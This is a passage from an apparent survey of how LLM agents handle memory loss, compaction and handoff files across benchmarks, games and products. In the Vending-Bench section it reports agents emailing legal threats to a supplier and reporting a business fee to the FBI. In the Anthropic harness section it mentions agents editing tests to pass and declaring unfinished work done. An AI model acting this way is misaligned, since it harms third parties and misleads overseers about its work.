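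After the full training, the model did better with compaction than with the longer window. It also needed fewer compactions and fewer tool calls than before, which suggests it spent less effort finding things out again. Its summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, but they got shorter when training rewarded only the actions.

Rewarding a summary based on the final outcome is imprecise, because that outcome also depends on many later actions and perhaps on further compactions. *RECAP* (2026) proposes adding a separate reward for the effect of each compaction.

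### Progress records outside the model

Some information is too exact to leave to a summary, such as which of 100 items an agent has already collected. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of task by asking them to find between 10 and 100 files and similar items in a software project. A program checked each submission, and an agent succeeded only if it found enough different valid items within a step limit.

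Agents often submitted the same items repeatedly or stopped too early. Cai and colleagues then had the harness, instead of the agent, keep track of what the agent had submitted and which pages of search results it had seen. The table shows how GPT-4.1 did on 36 tasks as they added parts of this system.

| What the harness did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bookkeeping | 30.6% |
| Refused to let the agent finish early | 38.9% |
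| Also kept track of search pages | 44.4% |
| Also removed duplicates and submitted items from a buffer of those already seen | 72.2% |

Removing duplicates did not raise success by itself, and a version with everything except the buffer also scored 44.4%. The last 28 points therefore came from the harness turning items the agent had seen into submissions, not just recording them. Because the harness did part of the agent's work, the full system is a poor measure of what notes alone can recover.

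With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, two general-purpose memory systems both reached 72.2%, about the same as the specialised harness (69.4% and 77.8% in its two versions). The plain agents scored 30.6% and 16.7%. Counting remained hard even for commercial coding agents. Claude Code and Codex each solved seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but three of nine that asked for 100. Prompting them to keep a checklist made no difference to success.

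### The cost of compacting often

Compaction takes time and money even when it doesn't make the result worse. With the small models and low thresholds that Chen and colleagues tested in *Slipstream*, writing summaries took 26 to 44% of the running time, because the agent had to wait for each one. The Slipstream system, which writes the summary while the agent keeps working, cut the running time by up to 39.7%.

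*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 questions that required searching files, databases, documents and sometimes the web. It is the most extreme test of frequent compaction because, with compaction on, the agent rewrote its memory after every step. The memory listed the goal, the work done so far, computed values with the evidence for them, and open questions.

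On average, repeated compaction changed accuracy by at most two points for each group of models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest in the test, lost 2.0 points. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which often answered without looking at the data, gained 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which tended to give up too soon, lost 1.2. These last two improved on the longest tasks, where they gave up less often, but lost 8 points on short tasks, because there was little to compress and every rewrite risked losing information.

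Compaction raised the price per task for every group, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. It kept each prompt at about three times its starting length, while an uncompacted history grew to 14 times. But agents with compaction made about four times as many model calls, or three times as many if they also had a written description of the data, so they read 4 to 17% more text in total. They also wrote 2.3 to 3.5 times as much, and written text costs more per token.

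Some of the extra calls were rewrites of the memory, but others came from agents repeating work. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 made at least 100 calls in 42% of its runs with compaction and in none of its runs without it. In one case it had recorded the right answer by its ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to check it. Four out of five of the repeated actions by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 checked a value that was still in memory. The agents apparently treated these values as unreliable, perhaps because a line in a summary is less convincing than the calculation itself.

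### Why these results differ from CompAct-Bench

In CompAct-Bench, a single compaction appeared to make strong agents fail a large share of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. Salle and colleagues found no measurable loss for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 over many hours and many compactions. The two experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the loss.

| | CompAct-Bench, coding tasks | Salle and colleagues |
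|---|---|---|
| History at compaction | 2,300 to 5,500 tokens on average | 160,000 to 380,000 tokens |
| Summary length | Fixed at about 10% of the history | Up to the model |
| Task instructions | Kept word for word | Kept only if the summary repeats them |
| Remaining work | No more steps than the original run | A limit of 6 or 10 hours |
| Score | Pass or fail | Partial credit |
| Point of comparison | 100% without interruption | The same agent with fewer compactions |

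The last row means that the two experiments measure different things. Chen and colleagues estimate how much worse agents perform when they are interrupted at all, while Salle and colleagues estimate the effect of additional compactions, because GPT-5.4 compacted about twice per run even at their highest threshold. If the first compaction caused most of the drop in performance, Salle and colleagues' comparison would miss it.

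Partial credit also hides small losses, because forgetting one detail may lose an agent only a few items on a rubric but can fail the whole task in CompAct-Bench. This can't be the main reason, because the untrained model in *CompactionRL* lost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, which is also pass or fail.

Summary length probably matters less than it seems. Chen and colleagues asked three models to summarise long office histories, averaging about 272,000 characters. The models' summaries were 12 to 14% of the original length, whether the request was for 20% or 80%. Models seem to write a few tens of thousands of characters at most, even when allowed more. In the short coding histories, however, the 10% limit may have cut useful details.

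The most important difference is probably the number of steps available. Suppose an agent needs five steps after each compaction to reread its files and work out where it was. If a 20-step CompAct-Bench task were interrupted after step 15, recovery would use up all the remaining steps. Opus 4.6 took about 1,400 steps in a ProgramBench run and compacted around five times at the lowest threshold, so it would spend less than 2% of its steps recovering. The agents in *CompactionRL* could take up to 250 turns, and those of Sourati and colleagues up to 300 steps, and neither group lost much accuracy. The questions Sourati and colleagues used also required searching for information, where losses on CompAct-Bench were much larger than in coding.

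The same reasoning may explain the exception. At the lowest threshold on PaperBench, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about once every 15 to 25 steps. If it needed five steps to recover each time, recovery would take up 20 to 33% of its work. A long time limit helps much less if the agent repeatedly has to work out where it left off.

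## Long runs in games and simulated businesses

Researchers also test agents on games and simulated businesses, which can run for thousands of steps and produce far more text than any context window holds. Progress is easy to measure, for example by counting the eight badges a player collects on the way to the end of *Pokémon Red* or by checking a simulated shop's bank balance. The game also preserves part of the agent's work, as files do for a coding agent. An agent that loses its history still has its team, its items and its place on the map, but not its plans or what it had worked out about the rules.

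Long runs have two problems that rarely matter in short ones. A wrong note can mislead the agent for thousands of steps, and the agent has to keep deciding what is worth recording as its situation changes.

### A vending machine and a limited memory

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early test of this kind from the company Andon Labs, had agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds wholesalers, orders stock by email and sets prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's net worth at the end.

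At each step the model received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. Older text disappeared unless the agent had saved it in a scratchpad, a table of named values or a searchable database. Backlund and Petersson also tried windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens with GPT-4o mini, and the agents with more history did worse.

They ran each setting only five times. With the 30,000-token window, two of GPT-4o mini's five runs made money, so the order of the three window sizes could easily be due to chance. If one size made a profit in 40% of runs and another in 60%, detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 95 runs at each setting, and most runs took 5 to 10 hours.

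Every model had runs that broke down. To see whether a full memory was responsible, Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling anything with the day its history filled the context window.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Day memory filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 52 | 86 |
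| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 57 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 111 | 25 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. Even the higher correlation would not prove that memory limits cause the breakdowns, because an agent that does less each day fills its window later and also gets through more days before it reaches 2,000 messages.

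Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the context window had filled. This is evidence against the explanation Backlund and Petersson set out to test, that a growing input confuses the model. Forgetting remains a possible explanation, because the agent starts to lose its oldest history only once the window is full.

The transcripts support their conclusion better. An agent typically received an expected delivery date, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, and got an error when it tried to stock them. The goods came later the same day, but by then the agent had turned to another explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, too early, and decided that its supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier legal threats every day, at first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business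 closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI. These agents had not forgotten anything they needed, but they had drawn a wrong conclusion and built on it in each new message, much as models in Laban and colleagues' conversations built on their own early guesses.

The agents also made little use of their external memory. Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never read one back. Agents with small windows used the memory tools no more than agents with large ones, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much good notes could have recovered.

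Andon Labs later extended the test. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year, and in an Arena version several agents compete, each with its own machine.

### What Claude models wrote down in Pokémon

For the Pokémon experiment in *The components of agent memory*, Anthropic gave each model a folder of notes that it could read and edit throughout the game. 机器之心 describes the folders of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Fable 5 after about 10,000 steps. The table adds two models from an earlier Anthropic post, as summarised by the blogger qingze in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*.

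| Model | Steps | Memory files | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14,000 | 31 | Stuck in the second town |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 10,000 | 413 | One badge |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14,000 | 10 | Three badges |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 10,000 | 9, plus an overview file | Four badges |

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a new file about every 24 steps, one for each battle, item and character it encountered, and spread them over 225 folders. The files went out of date as the game changed, and the agent spent more and more of its time going through them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

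Fable 5 recorded only information it would not see again in the game, so it left out its money and position, which were on the screen every turn. Its overview file held the current goal, plans for the next gym battles and rules for using its own notes, and two folders held routes and tactics. In theory, this is the right way to take notes. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

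At least one of Fable 5's notes was poorly supported. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded on the next try, and recorded the new timing as a rule. Catching is partly random, so one success is weak evidence that the timing helped.

The table doesn't show how much the notes contributed, because every model had a memory folder from the start and there is no score without one for comparison. Fable 5 is also a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 in other ways and would presumably have got further with the same notes. The number of files isn't a good guide, since Sonnet 3.5 wrote far fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and was still in the second town. Anthropic's Slay the Spire result doesn't show the notes' contribution either, because it gives only the ratio between two models' gains.

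Pokémon runs from different years are even harder to compare because the harness changes. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that earlier harnesses included a second copy of Claude that checked the player's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck. They also gave more general advice and more help with reading the screen, and they limited changes to the memory files to prevent mistakes. Nobody knows for certain how the older models would do in the current harness, and the post calls the game too long and expensive for a rigorous benchmark.

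### A wrong note and the review that fixed it

One of Anthropic's runs shows how a single error in memory can affect an agent. To progress, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. A ledge near the entrance leads back to the road the player came from, and the player can jump down it but not climb it. The agent used a nearby Pokémon Center, a place to heal, as its landmark, but its notes wrongly placed the Center on the east side instead of the west.

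When it left the Center, the agent therefore assumed it had already crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it went over the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so it concluded that it had just walked too far west. After going over the ledge three times, it wrote that it should stop looping. When an automatic message prompted it to continue, it went back to the previous city for supplies, and it never reached the next one, Cerulean City.

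Anthropic's researchers then applied dreaming, which reorganises an agent's memory between sessions, to the folder with the error. Claude compared its notes with records of its earlier sessions, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, the agent went straight back to Mt. Moon and then reached Cerulean City.

This tests memory better than the comparison between models does, because the notes changed while the task stayed the same. It is still one example, and it compares a wrong note with a corrected one. An agent with no note might have explored the area again and found the cave, or gone over the ledge for another reason.

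The review depended on the full session records, which had survived alongside the notes. The proposal for "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" would tend to favour keeping a short note and discarding the rest. A person could easily read the note, but without the records neither they nor the agent could check it against what had happened.

Offline review can also decide which notes an agent sees without searching for them. Claude Code starts each session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serve as an index to the rest of its notes, so an error there affects every session. Claude Code's documentation also warns that agents follow long instruction files less faithfully, so the review should also keep the index short and move details elsewhere.

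A review can lose information too. In a simulated company acquisition, several agents built a shared wiki from a set of contracts and overwrote one another's entries in a single table of contract terms. A legal brief written from the wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts graders looked for. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions so that one agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. Briefs based on the new wiki covered more of the facts.

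### Continual Harness on Pokémon

Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, ran Pokémon games with and without saved state, though their saved state is more than notes. It has four parts:

- *System prompt*: the agent's current instructions and strategy.
- *Memory*: facts and observations from the game so far.
- *Skills*: rules of thumb and short programs, such as a pathfinder, that the agent can use again.
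- *Sub-agents*: specialised helpers for jobs such as battles and puzzles.

At regular intervals, a separate call to the same model, the *Refiner*, rereads the recent play, looks for signs of trouble such as the agent walking in circles, and edits all four parts. It also updates outdated memory entries and lowers the importance of areas the agent has left. This resembles Anthropic's offline review, but happens during the run.

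The alternative was a minimal harness with a generic prompt, the current screen, a text map and the buttons, but none of the saved parts. The table gives median results on *Pokémon Emerald* from at least three 24-hour runs per setting. The full set of milestones has 31 steps.

| Model | Harness | Milestones reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Minimal | 98% | $215 |
| | Continual Harness, from scratch | 100% | $130 |
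| | Continual Harness, with state from an earlier run | 96–100% | $110–140 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal | 77% | $30 |
| | Continual Harness, with state from an earlier run, still refining | 80% | $42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 20% | $11 |
| | Continual Harness, all versions | 3–13% | Similar or higher |

The strongest model got almost as far without the saved state but cost about 65% more. This is consistent with the coding experiments, where an agent that had lost its history mostly needed extra steps. The weakest model did worse when it had to maintain the state itself.

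The comparison switches all four parts on or off together, so it can't isolate the effect of memory. One result within Continual Harness comes closer. On *Pokémon Red*, an agent that began a new game with the state saved from an earlier run reached every milestone in fewer button presses than an agent that started from scratch. Both had the same model and Refiner, so the gain came from memory, though the saved state was from a run that had gone well.

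In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, the useful state kept changing over a long run. Over thousands of turns of *Pokémon Yellow Legacy*, the agent never settled on a final set of skills and sub-agents. It kept editing a few navigation and battle helpers, and its battle instructions grew, got simpler and grew again.

### Saved skills in games with unknown rules

The models may have learned a lot about Pokémon in training, which would make forgetting less harmful. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, removes most of this advantage. The agent receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

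In a follow-up blog post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten reports a test on the 25 public games. The comparison system was based on Hermes, used the same Gemini model and could also save notes and skills.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions per completed level, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |

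Hermes had the tools to save what it learned but hardly used them. Of its 18,717 tool calls, 86% ran code and about 13 (0.07%) saved a skill or a memory. It kept rewriting the same kinds of program, such as search routines and code to read the board. In Continual Harness, saved skills produced 62% of the actions.

That 62% measures how often the agent used its skills. The experiment did not remove the skills, or any other part, to measure its effect, and each game ran only once. The difference in actions per level partly reflects the stopping rules, because Continual Harness stopped a level after five times the human number of actions, while Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions per game.

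For this test, Karten and colleagues gave every memory entry a confidence score, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule the agent had confirmed repeatedly. Fable 5's rule about catching Magikarp would have scored 4, the score for a rule confirmed once.

What an agent learns in one set of games may not help in another. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) let models revise their own harnesses on some ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the results on games they had not used for the revisions. Many of the final harnesses cost less to run, but only five of 18 such harnesses gained more than five points on the new games.

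### Two ways to carry state in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the organization's two official test setups, which differ largely in memory. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning the model produces before it answers, from one call to the next, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

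In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. It scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, using a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at every turn. OpenAI changed both settings together for this comparison, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

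According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific features keeps comparisons between models fair. It now reports results both with and without those features. These are its results for GPT-6 Astra on games that are not public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
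| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the fuller state, effort barely affected the score. With notes alone, the score fell by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. It rose from 17.5% at low effort to 35.2% with no private reasoning, plausibly because a model that cannot reason privately has to put its thinking into visible text, which the Standard harness can keep.

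The loss is much larger than in Salle and colleagues' long coding tasks, where more frequent compaction did not measurably hurt the newer models. In a coding project the agent can reread its files, but the board in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't display the rules, so what the agent has worked out exists only in its history. The harness also discarded the reasoning after every action rather than once every few hundred thousand tokens.

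Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so they have rarely practised working the way the Standard harness requires. Both setups preserve some information, so the gap measures how much is lost by keeping only notes, not how badly an agent with no notes would do.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a newer model, GPT-6.2, at 100% in November 2026. The page gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how much lower GPT-6.2 would score with only its own notes.

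## Reports from developers and from systems in use

Developers who want an agent to build a whole application run into the same memory problem seen in the benchmarks, and since late 2025 several have published how they deal with it. Usually each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and anything the next session needs has to be saved in files. Most of these reports describe a few projects with no comparison run, so they are better evidence of what is feasible than of how much worse agents perform when they forget.

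### Starting each session from files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes the best-known handoff procedure. Anthropic had run Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop over many context windows on short requests, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session found undocumented, half-written code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the app to work again. Later in a project, a new session would see many working features and declare the job done.

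The code survived in both cases, but it didn't show what the previous session had intended or what was still missing. Anthropic's remedy was to have the agents write this down. The first session has its own prompt and prepares the project:

1. It expands the request into a list of features, with steps for testing each one. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing.
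2. It writes a script, init.sh, for setting up the project.
3. It creates a log, claude-progress.txt, where agents record what they have done.
4. It saves the files in git, a version-control system that keeps earlier versions along with a message describing each change.

In every later session, the agent checks which folder it is in, reads the git history, the progress log and the feature list, runs the setup script, and then builds one feature, according to ZenML's summary of the post, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025). Anthropic's documentation for its *Memory tool* says that the agent should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end, and update the log before the session ends. The agent isn't allowed to edit the tests, because that would be an easy way to make a feature pass.

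The list stays on disk word for word, so compaction cannot drop items from it, whereas the summaries in Salle and colleagues' runs often left out the task's rules.

The agent also has to read the files, and agents don't reliably do this on their own. In one run described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had four relevant notes in its store, a functioning memory tool and instructions to use it, but made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the harness put the notes into the context, an agent started using the tool and deleted a note that its own work had made obsolete. All 12 graded runs passed their tests, so the experiment can't show whether the notes improved the code. To get agents to read their files, Anthropic's memory tool automatically instructs them to view the memory folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context could be reset at any moment.

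According to a version of Anthropic's demonstration on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, each coding session can take 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take 17 to 50 hours. If the agent spent one minute reading its files at the start of each session (an assumed figure), that would take up 7 to 20% of the total time.

Anthropic did not publish success rates for agents with and without the files. VentureBeat quotes the company calling its procedure "one possible set of solutions" and notes that the demonstration covered only web applications. Anthropic expects some of the lessons to carry over to scientific research and financial modelling. Those fields should in theory be harder, because less of the progress is visible in files an agent can run and test.

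### When a reset beats compaction

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", meaning that it began to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window. Clearing the window entirely and starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff file fixed this, but compaction did not, even though a compaction summary contains much the same information as a handoff file.

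According to the post, a reset starts a new conversation. After compaction the same conversation continues, so the agent may still behave as if it were late in a long session. Sonnet 4.5's ability to track how many tokens it had left, which Anthropic had advertised, may also have made the problem worse. Whatever the cause, the reset did not help by improving recall. Its benefit resembles Laban and colleagues' result that models did better when they received the same facts in a fresh message than at the end of a confused conversation.

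Context resets use extra tokens and time, and they need a more complicated harness. They also soon stopped being useful, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) says they "had become dead weight". By Opus 4.5, the tendency to wrap up work early had largely gone, so Anthropic ran the whole build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

The March harness had more than compaction, which may be why its result differs from that of the November post, in which Opus 4.5 with compaction fell short of building a good web application. In the March harness, a planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The coding agent then built one feature per sprint, and before each sprint it agreed with a testing agent on what would count as finished. The agents communicated through files, and the agreement for one sprint had 27 criteria. Anthropic therefore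 showed that Opus 4.5 could work without the resets, but not that it could work without written records.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints too. The coding agent worked coherently for more than two hours on a music-production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. Anthropic kept the planner because the agent built a smaller application without it, and kept the tester because it still found missing features, such as audio clips that the user could not drag.

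Anthropic's engineer removed one component of the harness at a time to see what each contributed, after a more radical simplification had failed to match the original's performance. The method is sensible, but the results rest on one person's judgement of a few applications. In the post's most striking comparison, the full Opus 4.5 harness produced a game maker with a playable game, while a single agent produced one in which nothing responded to the controls. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the harness cost over 20 times as much and differed in its planning, testing and division of work.

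Other parts of harnesses have gone out of date in the same way. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Advice about resets may therefore not hold for models newer than the one it was written for.

Some developers prefer handoff files for a reason unrelated to scores. One wrote on the blog slhck.info (2026) that after compaction it was hard to see what the summary had kept, what it had discarded and which assumptions had survived. A handoff document gave the developer a natural point to stop and check the work.

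### A compiler built in nearly 2,000 sessions

The largest published example of work in blank sessions is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from scratch in almost 2,000 Claude Code sessions over two weeks, at a total cost of just under $20,000.

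Each agent ran in an endless loop. When a session ended, the harness opened a new one in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the working environment, with the same prompt and no history. The agents shared the following:

- a git repository with all the code
- a folder of lock files, in which an agent claimed a task by writing a short text file, so that two agents would not do the same work
- README and progress files, which the prompt told agents to update frequently
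- notes on failed approaches and remaining tasks, which an agent often kept when stuck on a bug
- a set of tests, whose results told each new session what was still broken

No agent was in charge, and Carlini added no other channel for messages. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and their feedback. To keep the context window clear, the test program printed only a few lines and wrote the rest to log files. An option let agents run a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

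The result was a compiler of 100,000 lines that can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generates is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisation turned off. Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project, called it something like "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

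The project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. The average session used about a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens, and cost about $10. Carlini notes that agents starting in a fresh container spend significant time orienting themselves, especially on large projects, but doesn't say how much. If this took 10% of each session's budget (an assumed figure), it would have cost about $2,000 in total.

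Bounded sessions and shared files can therefore work on a very large job, at least when the job suits them. This job suited them because the progress was all in code, the tests showed what remained, and models learn a lot about C compilers in training. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task rather than many separate tests, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them moving again by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only some files with the new compiler, so each agent could look for different bugs.

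No one knows what the same agents would have produced with unbroken memory. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. An agent that remembered the reasons for earlier code might have avoided some of this, but the size of the program and the number of agents changing it at once could also explain the problem. A run in a single context window is impossible, because the output alone would fill a million-token window 140 times.

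In a smaller experiment, a researcher could copy the project at its midpoint, delete the progress files and notes from one copy, and compare how many new tests each copy passes over the next 100 sessions. At $10 a session, the 200 sessions would cost about $2,000. The difference would measure how much the notes help beyond the code and the tests, which is the recovery that matters for a project of this kind.

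### Anthropic's search test

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks with many steps. Also giving the agent a memory tool, which lets it save notes to files, raised the gain to 39%.

Both percentages use the same baseline, so the effect of the memory tool on top of clearing is

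1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08

or about 8%. Three quarters of the total gain came from deleting text, which fits with the evidence that a shorter history can help an agent more than a full one.

The test isn't public, and Anthropic gave neither the number of tasks nor the baseline score. If the baseline were 50 out of 100, clearing would raise it to 64.5, and adding the memory tool would raise it to 69.5. On a test of 200 tasks, the extra five points would be ten tasks, which could easily be chance. Anthropic also didn't report a run with the memory tool and no clearing. An agent whose old search results stay in the context has less need for notes, so the tool's value probably depends on how much the harness deletes.

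In another test, a 100-turn web search, clearing old results cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out. This test compares them with agents that couldn't continue at all, so it doesn't measure how much forgetting hurts performance either.

### Searching old transcripts

Kumar recommends skipping the notes and letting agents search the full transcripts of earlier sessions. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026), who blogs for a company that had built a product on this idea, reports that the company tested agents with and without transcript search for months. The search didn't help on software tasks when the agents had other forms of context, and if anything may have made them worse.

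The proviso matters because the company's agents write careful commit messages, descriptions of each change and documentation, and they read these before working on a piece of code. The useful parts of a transcript are therefore already next to the code. Searching the transcripts mostly adds things an earlier agent chose not to write down and text the new agent has already read elsewhere. Salle and colleagues similarly found that saving the full history to a file did not improve scores on long coding tasks.

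Kumar's evidence comes from memory benchmarks, whose questions often depend on something a user said once in conversation, and a transcript may be the only record of it. The two reports can both be right, because the alternative to transcript search is an empty store in Kumar's case and good documentation in the other.

The company published no scores, task counts or margins of error, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The finding is more credible because it went against a product the company had invested in, though the company still sells other tools for agents. A reader also objected that a line of code may be the result of dozens of earlier manual fixes, and that the written description of the change may mention only one. The documentation would then be a poor substitute for the history.

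Automatic note-taking did no better for this company. Each week, its agents review code changes, chat messages and documents, and propose updates to their own instructions. People must approve every update, and they accept fewer than 20%. theahura concludes that the rejected updates would have made the model worse, but people may also reject harmless or redundant changes. It is more telling that no agent ever removed outdated context over thousands of sessions. In AgingBench, notes that a strong model managed itself lost very little, so the problem may depend on the instructions and the model.

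*Scaling Managed Agents* describes an Anthropic system that keeps a complete record of each session outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of this record, for example to reread the events just before a certain action, and a new harness can resume from it after a crash. Compaction alone would permanently discard some of the context, but the record lets the harness recover it. Anthropic gives no figures for how often agents benefit from going back to the record.

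### Products with memory on and off

Little measured field data exists on agents working with and without memory. These are the main figures from 2026.

| Product | Measure | Without memory | With memory | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot coding agent | Pull requests merged | 83% | 90% | A/B test |
| Copilot code review | Positive feedback on comments | 75% | 77% | A/B test |
| Rakuten's agents | Critical errors on the first pass | Not stated | 97% fewer | Customer's pilot |
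| Wisedocs | Speed of checking documents | Not stated | 30% faster | Customer's statement |

The best evidence comes from *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026). Copilot is GitHub's family of coding agents. One writes code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a person can accept (merge) or decline. Another reviews pull requests.

When a Copilot agent finds something that could matter for later tasks, it saves a short fact, the reason for it and citations of the lines of code that support it. One such fact is that a version number has to match in three files. At the start of each session, the harness inserts the most recent facts for that repository into the prompt. The agent has to check the cited lines before relying on a fact, and it saves a corrected version if the code has changed. GitHub also deletes facts after 28 days. These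 measures guard against the outdated records that made append-only memory worse than none in the TEPA test. GitHub planted false facts in some repositories and reports that agents consistently noticed and corrected them.

The seven-point rise in merges is a large effect, cutting the share of unmerged pull requests from 17% to 10%, a normalised gain of 41%. For code review, the normalised gain was 8%. GitHub calls both differences highly significant, with p-values below 0.00001. Reaching that level would take about 900 pull requests in each group for the difference in merges, and about 18,000 rated comments in each group for the difference in feedback. These estimates are probably low because they treat every case as independent, while pull requests from the same project tend to succeed or fail together.

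GitHub doesn't give the sample sizes or say whether it assigned memory by user, project or task. A merged pull request may contain bugs, and users may reject a good one for other reasons. The agent without memory still had the whole repository, including any documentation, so the seven-point difference measures what saved facts add beyond what is in the repository.

Controlled tests on coding tasks have been less favourable. *VibeMemBench* (2026) ran agents on real repositories with memory on and off. In 11 of its 12 combinations of agent and memory system, the agent did no better than with memory off, according to *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026). The instruction files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested made no significant difference either. Benchmarks may miss some of memory's benefit because they run tests on the code, while a person deciding whether to merge it also checks that it follows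 the project's conventions. An agent may not be able to infer a convention from the code near its task, and a saved fact can supply it. In GitHub's own offline test, memory improved code review by only 3% in precision and 4% in recall.

GitHub turned memory on by default for individual Copilot subscribers, as it announced in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

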